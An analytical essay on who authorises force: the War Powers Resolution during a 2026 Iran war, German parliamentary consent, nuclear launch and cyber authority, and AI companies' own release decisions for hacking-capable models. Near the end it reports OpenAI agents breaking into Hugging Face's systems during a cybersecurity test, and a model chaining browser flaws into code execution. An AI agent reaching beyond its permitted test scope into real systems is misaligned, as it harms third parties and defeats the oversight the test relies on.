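*The War Powers Resolution*, by the Congressional Research Service, counts 168 reports that presidents sent Congress under the law between 1975 and March 2017. Only one, in 1975, cited the subsection that starts the law's time limit on military action. The president sent it after Cambodian forces seized the American ship *Mayaguez*, and the military operation in response was already over by then.

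The law does not define "hostilities". The House committee's report said the word covered a confrontation in which nobody had fired but there was a clear danger of armed conflict. In 1975 the State Department told Congress that it used the word more narrowly, to mean that American units were actively exchanging fire with an enemy. Just Security argues that the committee's meaning should carry more weight, because Congress wrote the law and the executive branch had tried to veto it. That seems right, but presidents have taken advantage of the lack of a definition in the statute.

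American forces joined a NATO bombing campaign in Libya in March 2011, and Congress had not authorised it by the 60-day deadline. The Obama administration then argued that the operation did not amount to hostilities because its mission and use of force were limited, American forces faced little danger and the fighting was unlikely to escalate. Lawyers at the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel disagreed, as did the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which approved legislation describing the operation as hostilities. In June the House voted against authorising the campaign but also rejected a bill to restrict its funding. The campaign continued until October.

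The Trump administration went further in November 2025, when an official told the Washington Post that US strikes on alleged drug boats in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific were not hostilities because the crews could not hit back at American personnel. Yet the administration had reported the same kind of strike to Congress that September, which Just Security argues it could only have done because it considered the strikes hostilities. The official considered only the danger to Americans. By that standard, a president with better long-range weapons would have less need to ask Congress, regardless of how many people the strikes kill.

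Other presidents have treated a long conflict as a series of short ones. During the "Tanker War" in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988, the Reagan administration reported each clash with Iran separately and sometimes added that it considered the matter closed. The fighting lasted at least ten months. The Obama administration sent Congress reports only days apart early in the campaign against Islamic State, and President Biden later treated several years of strikes on Iran-backed militias as separate incidents. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, calls this "salami slicing", because each incident, counted separately, lasts less than 60 days.

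### Iran in 2025 and 2026

The War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit cannot affect an operation that ends within days. In June 2025 American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and the Senate rejected a resolution to require approval for further attacks by 53 votes to 47, according to Ruhl. By then the strikes were over. Only the duty to consult Congress beforehand could have made a difference, and that duty has no deadline or penalty.

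The war that began on 28 February 2026 lasted much longer. Trump reported it to Congress on 2 March in a letter that mostly reused the wording of President Clinton's 1999 letter on Kosovo (Defense One, 2026). On 4 March the Senate voted against stopping the war, and the House did the same the next day by 219 votes to 212 (KIOS, *House rejects measure to constrain Trump's authorities in Iran*, 2026). Most Republicans supported the attack, which had already killed Iran's supreme leader.

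The 60 days ran out on 1 May. The day before, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that a ceasefire pauses or stops the clock. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress did not need to act because the country was not at war, according to CBS News' *Senate rejects Democrats' 6th Iran war powers resolution ahead of 60-day deadline*. Trump then wrote to Congress that nobody had exchanged fire since 7 April, when he ordered a ceasefire, and that the hostilities had "terminated". He also told reporters that he did not think requiring an authorisation was constitutional, according to Semafor's *Trump seeks to deflate Iran authorization push* (2026), but he left that claim out of the letter.

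The letter is hard to defend. American ships had been blockading Iranian ports since 13 April, and on 19 April a destroyer fired on and disabled an Iranian vessel, which Marines then seized. In *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* (2026), Anderson, a former State Department lawyer, adds that the law doesn't require an exchange of fire, because it also covers situations in which hostilities are clearly imminent. Trump was threatening to resume attacks at any moment. Earlier presidents had mostly used the argument about separate incidents when they could plausibly say they expected no more fighting.

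American strikes resumed on 7 July, and Trump sent Congress a new notice. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, accepted that the 60-day limit had restarted that month, according to IBTimes UK's *'The Clock Is Ticking'*. Even on that view, the limit expired in early September, more than six months after the first attack. The Senate had voted on war powers motions fifteen times in 2026 by 19 November, according to Hindustan Times' *US Senate Republicans block resolution seeking to end Trump's military operations* (2026). The table shows the main votes in the two chambers.

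| Date in 2026 | Chamber | For limiting the war | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 March | House | 212 | 219 | Failed |
| 16 April | House | 213 | 214 | Failed |
| 30 April | Senate | 47 | 50 | Failed |
| 23 June | Senate | Narrow majority | | Adopted a House resolution |
| 23 July | House | 214 | 208 | Adopted |
| 23 July | Senate | 47 | 49 | Failed |
| September | House | 220 | 204 | Adopted |
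| 24 September | Senate | 49 | 50 | Failed |
| 19 November | Senate | 48 | 51 | Failed |

The June vote was the first time since 1973 that both chambers had directed a president to remove forces from hostilities, as Zengerle (2026) reported in *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*. It came 115 days into the war. But the measure was a concurrent resolution, and Trump ignored it, according to Murray in *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump's war in Iran*. A separate effort to pass a binding resolution failed the next day, after Trump confronted Republican senators over lunch.

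### How long Congress takes to authorise force

Congress took 115 days to agree to tell a president to stop military action, but it has usually acted much faster when a president asked for permission to start it. The table counts from the day the president asked or, in 2001, from the day the White House gave congressional leaders a draft.

| Request | Days until both chambers had voted | Days until the president signed | Days until the main US attack |
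|---|---|---|---|
| War with Japan, 8 December 1941 | 0 | 0 | Already fighting |
| Gulf War, 8 January 1991 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Response to the 11 September attacks, 12 September 2001 | 2 | 6 | 25 |
| Iraq, 19 September 2002 | 22 | 27 | 181 |

In 1941 the president could fight back without waiting for Congress, because Japan had attacked Pearl Harbor the day before the vote. In the other three cases, the armed forces needed more time to prepare than Congress needed to decide. President George H.W. Bush had been sending troops to the Gulf since August 1990, and the United Nations had given Iraq until 15 January 1991 to leave Kuwait, so he would probably not have attacked much sooner without a vote. President George W. Bush had authority to invade Iraq in October 2002 but waited until March 2003. Congress was consulted while necessary preparations were under way, so the consultation caused little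 or no delay.

Four cases are too few to show that Congress always decides quickly, and presidents tend to ask when they expect to win. After the attacks of 1941 and 2001, few members were willing to argue. Clinton in Kosovo and Obama in Libya fought without authorisation, and the House later declined to authorise either campaign. Had they waited for its consent, they might never have received it. A president who thinks an operation is necessary will see harm in a refusal as well as in a delay.

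Counting days of delay also leaves out the harm done if consultation reveals the plan. A public debate in February 2026 would have warned Iran's leaders that an attack might be coming, and the supreme leader might have gone into hiding. Confidential consultation with a few members of Congress would reduce that risk, but it would not produce a public vote. This is probably the best remaining argument for acting before consulting, although it fits a surprise attack much better than a war that lasts for months, because the president no longer has a secret to protect after the first strike.

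### What harm has come from waiting, and from not waiting

Waiting for Congress caused no obvious military loss after any of the four requests in the table. The best candidate for such harm is Syria in 2013, where consultation began with a vote in Britain. On 21 August the Syrian government killed hundreds of people with sarin gas near Damascus. Prime Minister David Cameron recalled Parliament, and eight days after the attack the House of Commons rejected his motion in favour of a military response by 285 votes to 272. The motion promised a second vote before British forces joined any strikes. No law required Cameron to ask, because British prime ministers inherit the power to use force from the Crown, but he said he would respect the result.

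Two days later Obama announced that he would ask Congress before striking Syria. Neither chamber held a final vote, because Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons and Syria agreed. International inspectors oversaw the removal or destruction of about 1,300 tonnes. But Syria had kept some or made more, and in 2017 its air force killed dozens of people with sarin. Critics of the delay can argue that strikes in 2013 might have deterred that attack, and defenders can reply that limited strikes would have destroyed far less of the stockpile. Nobody can settle that dispute, but the case shows that a pause can produce an option that was not available when it began.

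The harm done when Congress consented too quickly is easier to document. On 5 August 1964 President Johnson asked Congress to support military action in Southeast Asia after reports of two attacks on American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin. Both chambers agreed within two days, with only two votes against. The second attack almost certainly never happened. Congress took longer to authorise the war in Iraq in 2002, but the weapons of mass destruction that were the main reason for it did not exist.

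More time alone would not have been enough in either case. Members also needed a way to check the evidence, most of which came from the executive branch. When a legislature relies on the president's account of the facts, its vote adds consent to the decision but little knowledge. Its approval can make a mistake harder to reverse, because members who voted for a war become reluctant to admit they were wrong.

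Quick consent can also last much longer than anyone expected. The authorisation of September 2001 covered those responsible for the attacks and those who harboured them, but Congress set no end date, and presidents later used it against groups that did not exist in 2001. According to Anderson, officials in the first Trump administration suggested that it might cover Iran because Iran had dealings with some members of al-Qaeda, but the argument persuaded few people. That administration also cited the 2002 authorisation for Iraq to justify killing an Iranian general, and Congress did not rescind that authorisation until late 2025.

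### Does Congress restrain presidents anyway?

Ruhl concludes that the War Powers Resolution has failed and now serves mainly as a minimal reporting framework. He blames presidents, but also Congress and the courts, whose decades of silence made it easier for each president to go a little further than the last. He wants Congress to strengthen the law.

Anderson agrees that the 60-day limit is not the hard stop it may have been meant to be, but he thinks it still affects what presidents do. Presidents reduce or divide up operations so they can claim to be complying, partly because an open violation would be easier to challenge in court. The limit also gives members of the president's own party a neutral reason to oppose him. Senator Susan Collins, for example, switched sides on 30 April and explained that the law did not allow the war to continue beyond 60 days without authorisation.

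Later events support part of this. Tillis said in July that authorisation would become essential once his 60 days had passed, and in September he voted to limit the war. But by then the strikes had resumed, and the president had carried on despite both chambers voting against the war in June. The 60-day clock seems to have changed a few votes and the wording of the administration's letters. The evidence that it changed how much force Trump used is much weaker.

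The courts might still give the June resolution some effect. Judges have usually refused to hear war powers cases, partly because Congress as a whole had not opposed the president. Anderson notes that even a non-binding concurrent resolution could help show that the two branches directly conflict. The National Iranian American Council's political arm sued on 24 September, as Hurowitz (2026) reported in *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump's Iran War*. Eight Iranians who had lost relatives joined the case in November, and the plaintiffs asked for a ruling in December. They must first show standing, meaning an injury that the law allows a court to remedy.

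Congress's power over money is a stronger tool, because a president who needs a spending bill cannot easily veto it. Senators including Elizabeth Warren and Tim Kaine proposed an amendment that would bar the Pentagon from spending money on operations against Iran without authorisation, except to defend against attack, according to Common Dreams' *Warren Says 'Not One More Penny' for Trump's Illegal Iran War*. Senator Peter Welch warned, however, that the president can move money within the Pentagon. Democrats won both chambers in November, but Anderson's *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* (2026) notes that they will still lack the votes to overcome a Senate filibuster or a veto.

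Butler predicted in 1787 that a president would not make war unless the nation supported it, which suggests another kind of restraint. A president who asks Congress for a vote can share the blame if the war goes badly, instead of bearing it alone. Members of Congress have an incentive to avoid that vote, because they can then encourage the president in speeches and still criticise him if he loses. A president may therefore act alone because Congress would rather not commit itself, so the lack of a vote doesn't prove that he defied it.

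The record from the Korean War onwards fits this fairly well. President Truman sent forces to Korea in 1950 without authorisation, but in the next seven decades no president started another full-scale war that way. Small operations nearly always went ahead without a vote. In speeches from nearly two hundred crises since the Second World War, members of Congress had usually voiced support when presidents acted alone, except for isolated strikes and non-combat deployments that put few American lives at risk. Matthew Waxman, a law professor at Columbia, made the related argument in *The Power to Threaten War* (2014) that Congress has more influence over presidents' military threats than its lack of formal control suggests.

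Iran is a difficult case for this theory. Trump had the support of most Republicans in Congress when the war began, as the theory predicts, and he may also have expected a short operation. But by mid-November the war had cost $48.3 billion by the Pentagon's estimate, and at least 23 American troops had died. Voters punished his party in the midterm elections, and fear of this had not stopped him from starting the war or resuming it in July. Fear of blame restrains a president only if he expects to lose or expects the war to last until voters notice, and the blame itself comes after people have been killed.

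### Consent by silence in Germany

German law sets different defaults for different kinds of military mission. The Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that the government generally needs the consent of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, before sending armed forces into operations abroad. A 2005 act sets out how to obtain that consent. For an ordinary mission, the government submits a request that describes the purpose, area, maximum number of soldiers, expected length and cost, and the Bundestag votes on it. Members can accept or reject the request but not amend it, and if they don't vote, the government can't send the soldiers.

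Minor missions, such as sending a small reconnaissance team, have the opposite default. The government circulates its request, and the Bundestag is taken to have consented after seven days unless a parliamentary group or 5 percent of members ask for a full debate. Under this notice-and-wait rule, a small minority can insist on a vote but cannot block the mission alone. The government knows it will wait no more than seven days if nobody objects, and members can save their time for missions that worry them.

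In an emergency, the German government may act before the Bundestag consents. It must inform the Bundestag and request its consent without delay, and if the Bundestag refuses, the mission has to end. The Bundestag can also withdraw its consent later by a simple majority. Nobody can veto that decision, so a German government cannot continue a mission with only a third of the votes, as an American president can.

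The German procedure also has a gap for short operations. In February 2011 German military aircraft evacuated more than a hundred people from Libya, and the government never asked for the Bundestag's consent. The Constitutional Court decided in 2015 that the operation had needed consent in principle, but that the government did not have to seek it afterwards because the mission had ended before the Bundestag could vote. The American strikes of June 2025 also ended before a vote. The German government must at least explain such a mission to the Bundestag afterwards.

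Germany's procedure also suits planned missions with allies better than a major war, in which seven days could be far too long. It is no use for a nuclear launch, where the president may have only minutes. But it binds the government by law, while Britain relies on custom. Cameron's respect for the 2013 vote did not bind his successor, Theresa May, who ordered strikes on Syria in April 2018 while Parliament was in recess, citing the need for speed and secrecy. Members debated the strikes two days later.

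## Nuclear launch and cyber operations: authority given in advance

A nuclear attack on the United States could be over in half an hour, and military hackers may have only hours to use a flaw before someone repairs it. In both cases, American officials decided that consulting others at the moment of action would take too long. They left the nuclear decision to the president alone and prepared the options beforehand. For cyber operations, they first required wide consultation, then in 2018 allowed the military to act within limits set in advance.

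### From warning to launch

A missile fired from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast might take half as long. Within that time, according to the Congressional Research Service, the warning system would have to identify the attack, and the president would have to join an emergency conference with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military leaders, who would assess the attack and explain his options. An aide who is always nearby carries a case, known as the "football", that reportedly holds prepared war plans. The president would choose a plan, prove his identity with codes from a card he carries, and send the order to the Pentagon and to Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces.

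Some analysts estimate that the US president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide. According to *Loose Cannons* (Blair, 2020), carrying out a prepared plan with forces on alert would take only a few minutes more.

Nobody else has to agree to a president's launch order. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command. Officers must obey lawful orders. The Congressional Research Service thinks that officers who doubted an order was lawful would be more likely to discuss and adjust it with the president than to refuse it. In 1974, when many advisers considered President Nixon unstable, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told the Joint Chiefs to check any emergency order with him or the secretary of state first. Schlesinger had no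 legal authority to intervene, according to a commentary from the University of Maryland.

### Why one person decides

In 1948, the National Security Council adopted the rule that the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*. Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* explains that President Truman wanted to limit what his generals could do. Speed was not the original reason, since the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons then and no missile could cross an ocean. Blair's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* still counts civilian control among the system's main virtues.

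In the late 1950s, fear of a surprise attack led President Eisenhower to approve secret instructions that let certain commanders use nuclear weapons if the country was under attack and they could not reach him in time. From the 1960s, the government fitted weapons with coded locks to prevent unauthorised use.

Sole authority protects against a reckless general but not a reckless president. Blair also worried that officials and procedures could push a hesitant president into giving the order. When a president has only a few minutes to choose from a list of prepared attacks, the people who wrote the list have already made much of the decision.

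### Retaliation and first use

Even in retaliation, the president may have more than ten minutes. Bombers can take off early, and submarines would probably survive an attack, so he could wait and strike back later. The Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launching while an attack is under way. If he waited, the attack could destroy the country's land-based missiles and damage its command system, but launching on a false alarm would start a nuclear war. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack because a training scenario was running on the live system.

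Dumbacher describes a compromise called "decide under attack", in which the president would choose to retaliate but order the military to wait until a set hour. She thinks the military is unlikely to adopt it, because it might weaken deterrence and worry allies.

With first use, there is usually no incoming missile to set a deadline. The war with Iran left months for consultation. Slovic and McDermott (2026), in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, argued in May that the war had increased the risk of an unwise nuclear strike. Common Dreams' *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran* lists threats from April to September, including a question to the United Nations about whether to "annihilate the Islamic Republic". On 15 October President Trump said he would not use nuclear weapons against Iran. Congress approved the Gulf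 War in four days, so it could have debated nuclear use many times in those months.

A preemptive strike is a harder case. If intelligence suggested that an enemy was about to launch, a president might want to destroy its missiles first, and a public debate would give the enemy a reason to launch sooner. But the decision would rest on a guess about the enemy's intentions, so a second opinion would be especially valuable.

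### Proposals to restrain a first strike

Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu first proposed requiring a declaration of war before a nuclear first strike in 2016, when Barack Obama was president. Their current bill, the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*, would bar the government from spending money on a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. An ordinary authorisation of force would not be enough, and Congress has not declared war since the Second World War.

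The bill counts a strike as first use unless the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have confirmed to the president that "there has been a nuclear strike" on the United States, its territories or its allies. It doesn't specify whether missiles still in the air count. If they don't, the bill would prevent a president from retaliating before they landed. Yet people on both sides agree that a president under nuclear attack would have no time to consult Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service. A bill from Representative Scott Peters expressly exempts a launch on warning, according to congress.wiki's *The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025* (2025).

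In an interview with Princeton Alumni Weekly, Blair raised another problem with relying on a declaration of war. A war might last for years, and a president could make a terrible decision long after Congress declared war. The requirement for express authorisation reduces this risk, but Congress could give it when the war starts and have no say later.

*Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures* (Betts and Waxman, 2017) proposes involving two officials instead of Congress. The defense secretary would certify that the order came from the president, and the attorney general that it was legal. This is meant to keep the military from carrying out a reckless order, or from refusing a justified one because officers doubt that it is genuine or right. Certification would give officers a legal reason to resist a reckless order and more confidence in obeying a justified one. It would also make it harder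 for a hacker or a rogue aide to insert a false order.

| Proposal | What a first strike would need | When the requirement would not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Markey–Lieu bill | A declaration of war that expressly authorises the strike | After officials confirm a nuclear strike on the US or an ally |
| Peters bill | The defense secretary's certification to congressional leaders, at most seven days before | In a declared war, after a nuclear attack on the US or a listed ally, or when a missile is on its way |
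| Betts and Waxman | Certification by the defense secretary and the attorney general | Under enemy attack |

Under all three, a failure to respond would block the strike. The main weakness of certification is that the president chooses both officials and can dismiss them. If one refused, he would still have to find a replacement, which would take time and warn other people that something was wrong.

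None of these plans is close to becoming law. Senator Bob Corker, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, said after a 2017 hearing that he did "not see a legislative solution today", according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. Dumbacher reports that few members of Congress have signed on to the current bills. Whether Congress can limit the president's launch power at all is an unresolved legal question, as the Federation of American Scientists' *President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons* notes.

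### The constitutional objection and the deterrence reply

In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), Elaine Scarry, who teaches literature at Harvard, argues that the Constitution requires two kinds of consent to war. Congress has to debate and declare it, and then enough citizens have to be willing to fight. Nuclear weapons let a president kill millions of people without either. Scarry concludes that they are incompatible with constitutional government and that the country should give them up rather than only change how launches are authorised. Her point that presidents have needed willing soldiers resembles O'Keefe's worry that obedient AI systems would remove a restraint on them.

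The Markey–Lieu bill takes up the first half of her argument. It states that a nuclear first strike without a declaration of war would violate the Constitution, but it leaves the weapons and the president's power to retaliate in place.

Defenders of sole authority reply that nuclear weapons prevent war only if enemies believe the president can use them. Duke University's *The Danger of Tampering with America's Nuclear Command and Control System* (2017) credits the existing system with helping to deter nuclear use for more than seventy years. *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?* rejects both the Markey–Lieu bill and the certification plan. Allies without nuclear weapons also rely on American protection, and NATO's strategy has always kept open the option of using nuclear weapons first.

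This reply is strong for retaliation, because an enemy that could destroy the American government before it could retaliate might be tempted to try. It is weaker for first use, because an enemy considering a nuclear attack would still face retaliation under any of the three proposals. The United States might lose some ability to deter a conventional invasion of an ally. How much that matters depends on whether enemies believe an American president would start a nuclear war to stop such an invasion, and we can't tell whether they do from seventy years without a nuclear war.

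### Cyber operations before and after 2018

President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20) in October 2012. In its *Fact Sheet on Presidential Policy Directive 20* (2013), the White House promised a "whole-of-government approach" but kept the directive's contents classified. The text leaked later that year, and the National Security Archive holds a copy. The directive required the president's own approval for operations likely to have "significant consequences", defined to include loss of life, serious damage to property, retaliation against the United States and serious harm to its foreign policy or economy.

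Other departments also reviewed proposed operations. Supporters thought this helped the government consider the possible repercussions of an attack, while critics thought it caused needless delay, according to CyberScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded 'operational success,' Federal CISO says*. The directive did allow some quick action. The defense secretary could authorise certain emergency measures without asking the president first, as the Washington Free Beacon's *Cyber War Details Revealed* reported, and commanders could use cyber attacks within a military action the president had already approved.

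In August 2018 President Trump replaced PPD-20 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13). The Pentagon's general counsel said the memorandum allowed the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defense secretary for time-sensitive operations, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Receives Long Awaited Memorandum From White House on Cyber Policy*. Officials said other departments still took part, through a faster process.

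The most striking evidence of a change comes from a senior defence official quoted anonymously in *New authorities mean lots of new missions at Cyber Command* (Pomerleau, 2019). The official said he could count the operations conducted over eight to ten years under the old process "on less than two fingers", and that there had been "many more" in the months since August. Neither he nor his colleagues would give the new number. General Paul Nakasone, who led Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, told the Senate that its operations had improved in scope, speed and effectiveness, and credited both the new policy and Congress (Nakasone, 2019).

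All these officials had an interest in showing that the new rules worked. The old figure must also leave out some operations, because Cyber Command attacked the Islamic State's propaganda network in 2016. It may exclude attacks in wars that the president had already approved. NSPM-13 also coincided with other changes. Chesney (2019), in *CYBERCOM's Out-of-Network Operations*, points to a new doctrine of "persistent engagement" and new powers from Congress, and Cyber Command was gaining experience. The number of operations very probably rose, but outsiders can't tell by how much, or how much of the rise came from delegation.

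More operations don't necessarily make a country safer. Cyber Command reportedly knocked a Russian troll farm offline around the 2018 midterm elections, but Grant Schneider, the White House official who praised the new policy's "operational success", did not expect Russia to give up its own cyber attacks. The Cipher Brief's *Memo to POTUS* had called PPD-20 the president's main means of controlling escalation, while the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Do the Trump Administration's Changes to PPD-20 Mean* suggested that fears of escalation might be overblown. Both views are hard to test because so much of the record is classified.

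### What Congress added, and what it learnt

The defence authorisation act for 2019, which became law in the same month as NSPM-13, classed clandestine military cyber operations as a traditional military activity. This exempted them from the stricter rules for covert action, which require the president to approve each operation personally. The act also authorised active defence against China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to WisPolitics' *Cyberspace Solarium co-chairs urge President Biden to maintain cyberdeterrence posture*.

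In return, a separate 2017 law requires the defence secretary to notify Congress's armed services committees and defence spending subcommittees in writing within 48 hours after a sensitive military cyber operation. Reports under the War Powers Resolution have the same deadline, but the cyber notice does not set a time limit for ending the activity. Congress later narrowed the requirement to operations with at least a medium risk of, for example, side effects, detection or political retaliation. The Pentagon assesses that risk itself, so the committees may never hear of an operation that it wrongly considers low-risk.

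Members also waited more than 17 months to see NSPM-13, so until then they could receive notice of an operation without knowing what limits applied to it. Representative Jim Langevin said he was more confident in the safeguards after reading it. In 2022 Representative Mike Gallagher objected to the Biden administration's efforts to pull back the delegation and add oversight by other departments (WisPolitics, *U.S. Rep. Gallagher urges President to preserve National Security Policy Memorandum 13*). The policy remains classified, so the public can't see how far those efforts went.

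### What advance delegation gives up

The cyber rules are a clear example of authority given in advance. The president sets limits, the military acts within them without asking each time, and Congress receives a report soon afterwards. Individual operations don't have to wait for consultation, and the people who set the limits can take as long as they need to decide on them.

The main loss is the chance to stop a particular operation. If Congress learns from a report that an attack on one server also disabled a hospital, it can demand tighter limits for the next attack, but it's too late to stop the first. That may be acceptable when operations are frequent, small and mostly reversible, but not for a nuclear first strike, where one mistake could kill millions. The extreme form of advance authority would be to let a machine launch on its own, which US policy forbids. Presidents Biden and Xi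 agreed in 2024 that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Limits set in advance also can't cover every circumstance that turns out to matter. A commander may be allowed to disrupt a foreign network without knowing that diplomats are about to reach an agreement with its owner. Consulting other departments can catch such conflicts but brings back some of the delay. Limits also become outdated, as the 2001 authorisation of force did, unless an expiry date makes the people who set them reconsider.

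The government gives private companies less freedom. A presidential memorandum of August 2026 set up a programme for working with them against cybercrime, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Two directors, one chosen by the attorney general and one by the secretary of homeland security, must approve every package of cyber operations in writing before anyone acts. Criminals can move as fast as foreign hackers, so speed alone doesn't explain the stricter rule. One likely reason is that soldiers answer to a chain of command, while a company also answers to its owners.

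## Mythos Preview and after: the company decides

Under the August 2026 programme against cybercrime, two directors must approve every package of cyber operations by a private company, but no federal law requires approval before a company releases an AI model that can carry out such operations. Anthropic and OpenAI both built such models in 2026, and their executives decided who could use them.

### Sixty-three days of restricted access

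On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, but did not release it to the public. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the company called the model "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting flaws in existing code. Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, which describes what the model can do and how it might cause harm. It was the company's first model card for a model it was not selling. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reports that only a consortium of technology companies received access, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The companies were supposed to repair important software before attackers got an equally capable model.

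Anthropic named eleven partners at the launch, including Amazon Web Services, and also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic said that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws and that more than 99 percent of them were still unrepaired. The value of a head start therefore depended on how fast the software's owners could fix the flaws.

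Anthropic discussed the model with US officials, but they had no formal say. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage catastrophic risks from its models, does not seem to have settled the matter either. In the policy's log of changes, Anthropic (2026) discusses thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for AI that speeds up AI research, but none for hacking. Version 3.1 took effect five days before the announcement and stated more clearly that Anthropic could pause whenever it thought fit, even if the policy did not require it. So the executives could probably have released Mythos Preview to everyone without breaking a published rule.

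Anthropic said it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and planned to try them on a less risky model. Willison, a programmer who quoted that statement on his blog, was not one of the trusted partners. He still thought that the risks were credible and that giving those partners extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

On 9 June, 63 days after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for general use (the government had it switched off three days later). Fable 5 had safeguards against hacking and questions about sensitive biology. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing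 safeguards sufficient.

Hardly any of the 63 days was consultation delay, since Anthropic did not need anyone's consent. It spent at least part of the time building safeguards. If open-weight models are six months behind, 63 days is about a third of the defenders' head start. The Glasswing partners could use all of that time, but a small hospital outside the programme could benefit only if one of them repaired the software it ran on.

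### Who signs off at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives the decision to the company's leadership. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders reviews one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group then judges the remaining risk and recommends whether to deploy. Leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and its decision stands unless the board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees these decisions, intervenes. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a launch over safety concerns.

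According to AiNews, the framework also lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the industry norm. That norm falls when a rival becomes less careful, so OpenAI could keep its promise with weaker safeguards.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, because its models were reaching thresholds that had been hypothetical. In September it was still judging new models by the framework's thresholds. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a newer process, in which a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees and another before it goes to outsiders. OpenAI wrote that its staff's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by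 the board committee. This most naturally means that some determinations never reach either body.

Part of this system now has some basis in law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out the company's procedures for managing catastrophic risk, as California's SB 53 requires. The state can fine a large developer that breaks its published framework, although the developer still writes it.

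### Who signs off at Anthropic

Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decided whether to deploy a model. They had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The trust's members hold no shares in Anthropic and can appoint some of its directors.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies more on disclosure. Anthropic publishes safety goals, along with Risk Reports that estimate the risk from all its deployed models and explain why it decided to continue.

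GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes one case in which executives need approval from both the board and the trust. This applies when a decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger that one company's model adds to what other companies' models already create. On that basis, Anthropic could tell the public that the risk from the whole industry was unacceptably high and still go ahead.

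Reasoning from marginal risk can lead every company to proceed. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models, and an attacker needs only one. Withdrawing one model would achieve almost nothing, so each company could honestly conclude that its own marginal risk was small, and all five models would stay on the market. The board and trust might catch a weak version of this argument, but they would have trouble rejecting a correct one. Only an agreement between the companies, or a rule that applied to all of them, would solve the problem.

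Version 3.2 gave the trust more power on 29 April, three weeks after the Mythos announcement. The trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. Version 3.3 followed on 26 May and revised the threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

### What OpenAI did with Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was also finding signs that Astra, a different model, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited both as reasons to slow down. The table shows what OpenAI decided over the next few months.

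| Date in 2026 | Decision |
|---|---|
| August | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and holds back its largest planned run |
| 28 August | It restarts the large run under stricter security |
| 1 September | It rates Astra Critical and limits access to its advanced cyber abilities |
| 3 September | It releases GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations, with paying users to follow within days |
| Late September | It holds back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October |
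| 5 November | It gives GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers |
| 17 November | It releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a general goal. In tests described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the user's computer as soon as the browser opened a file.

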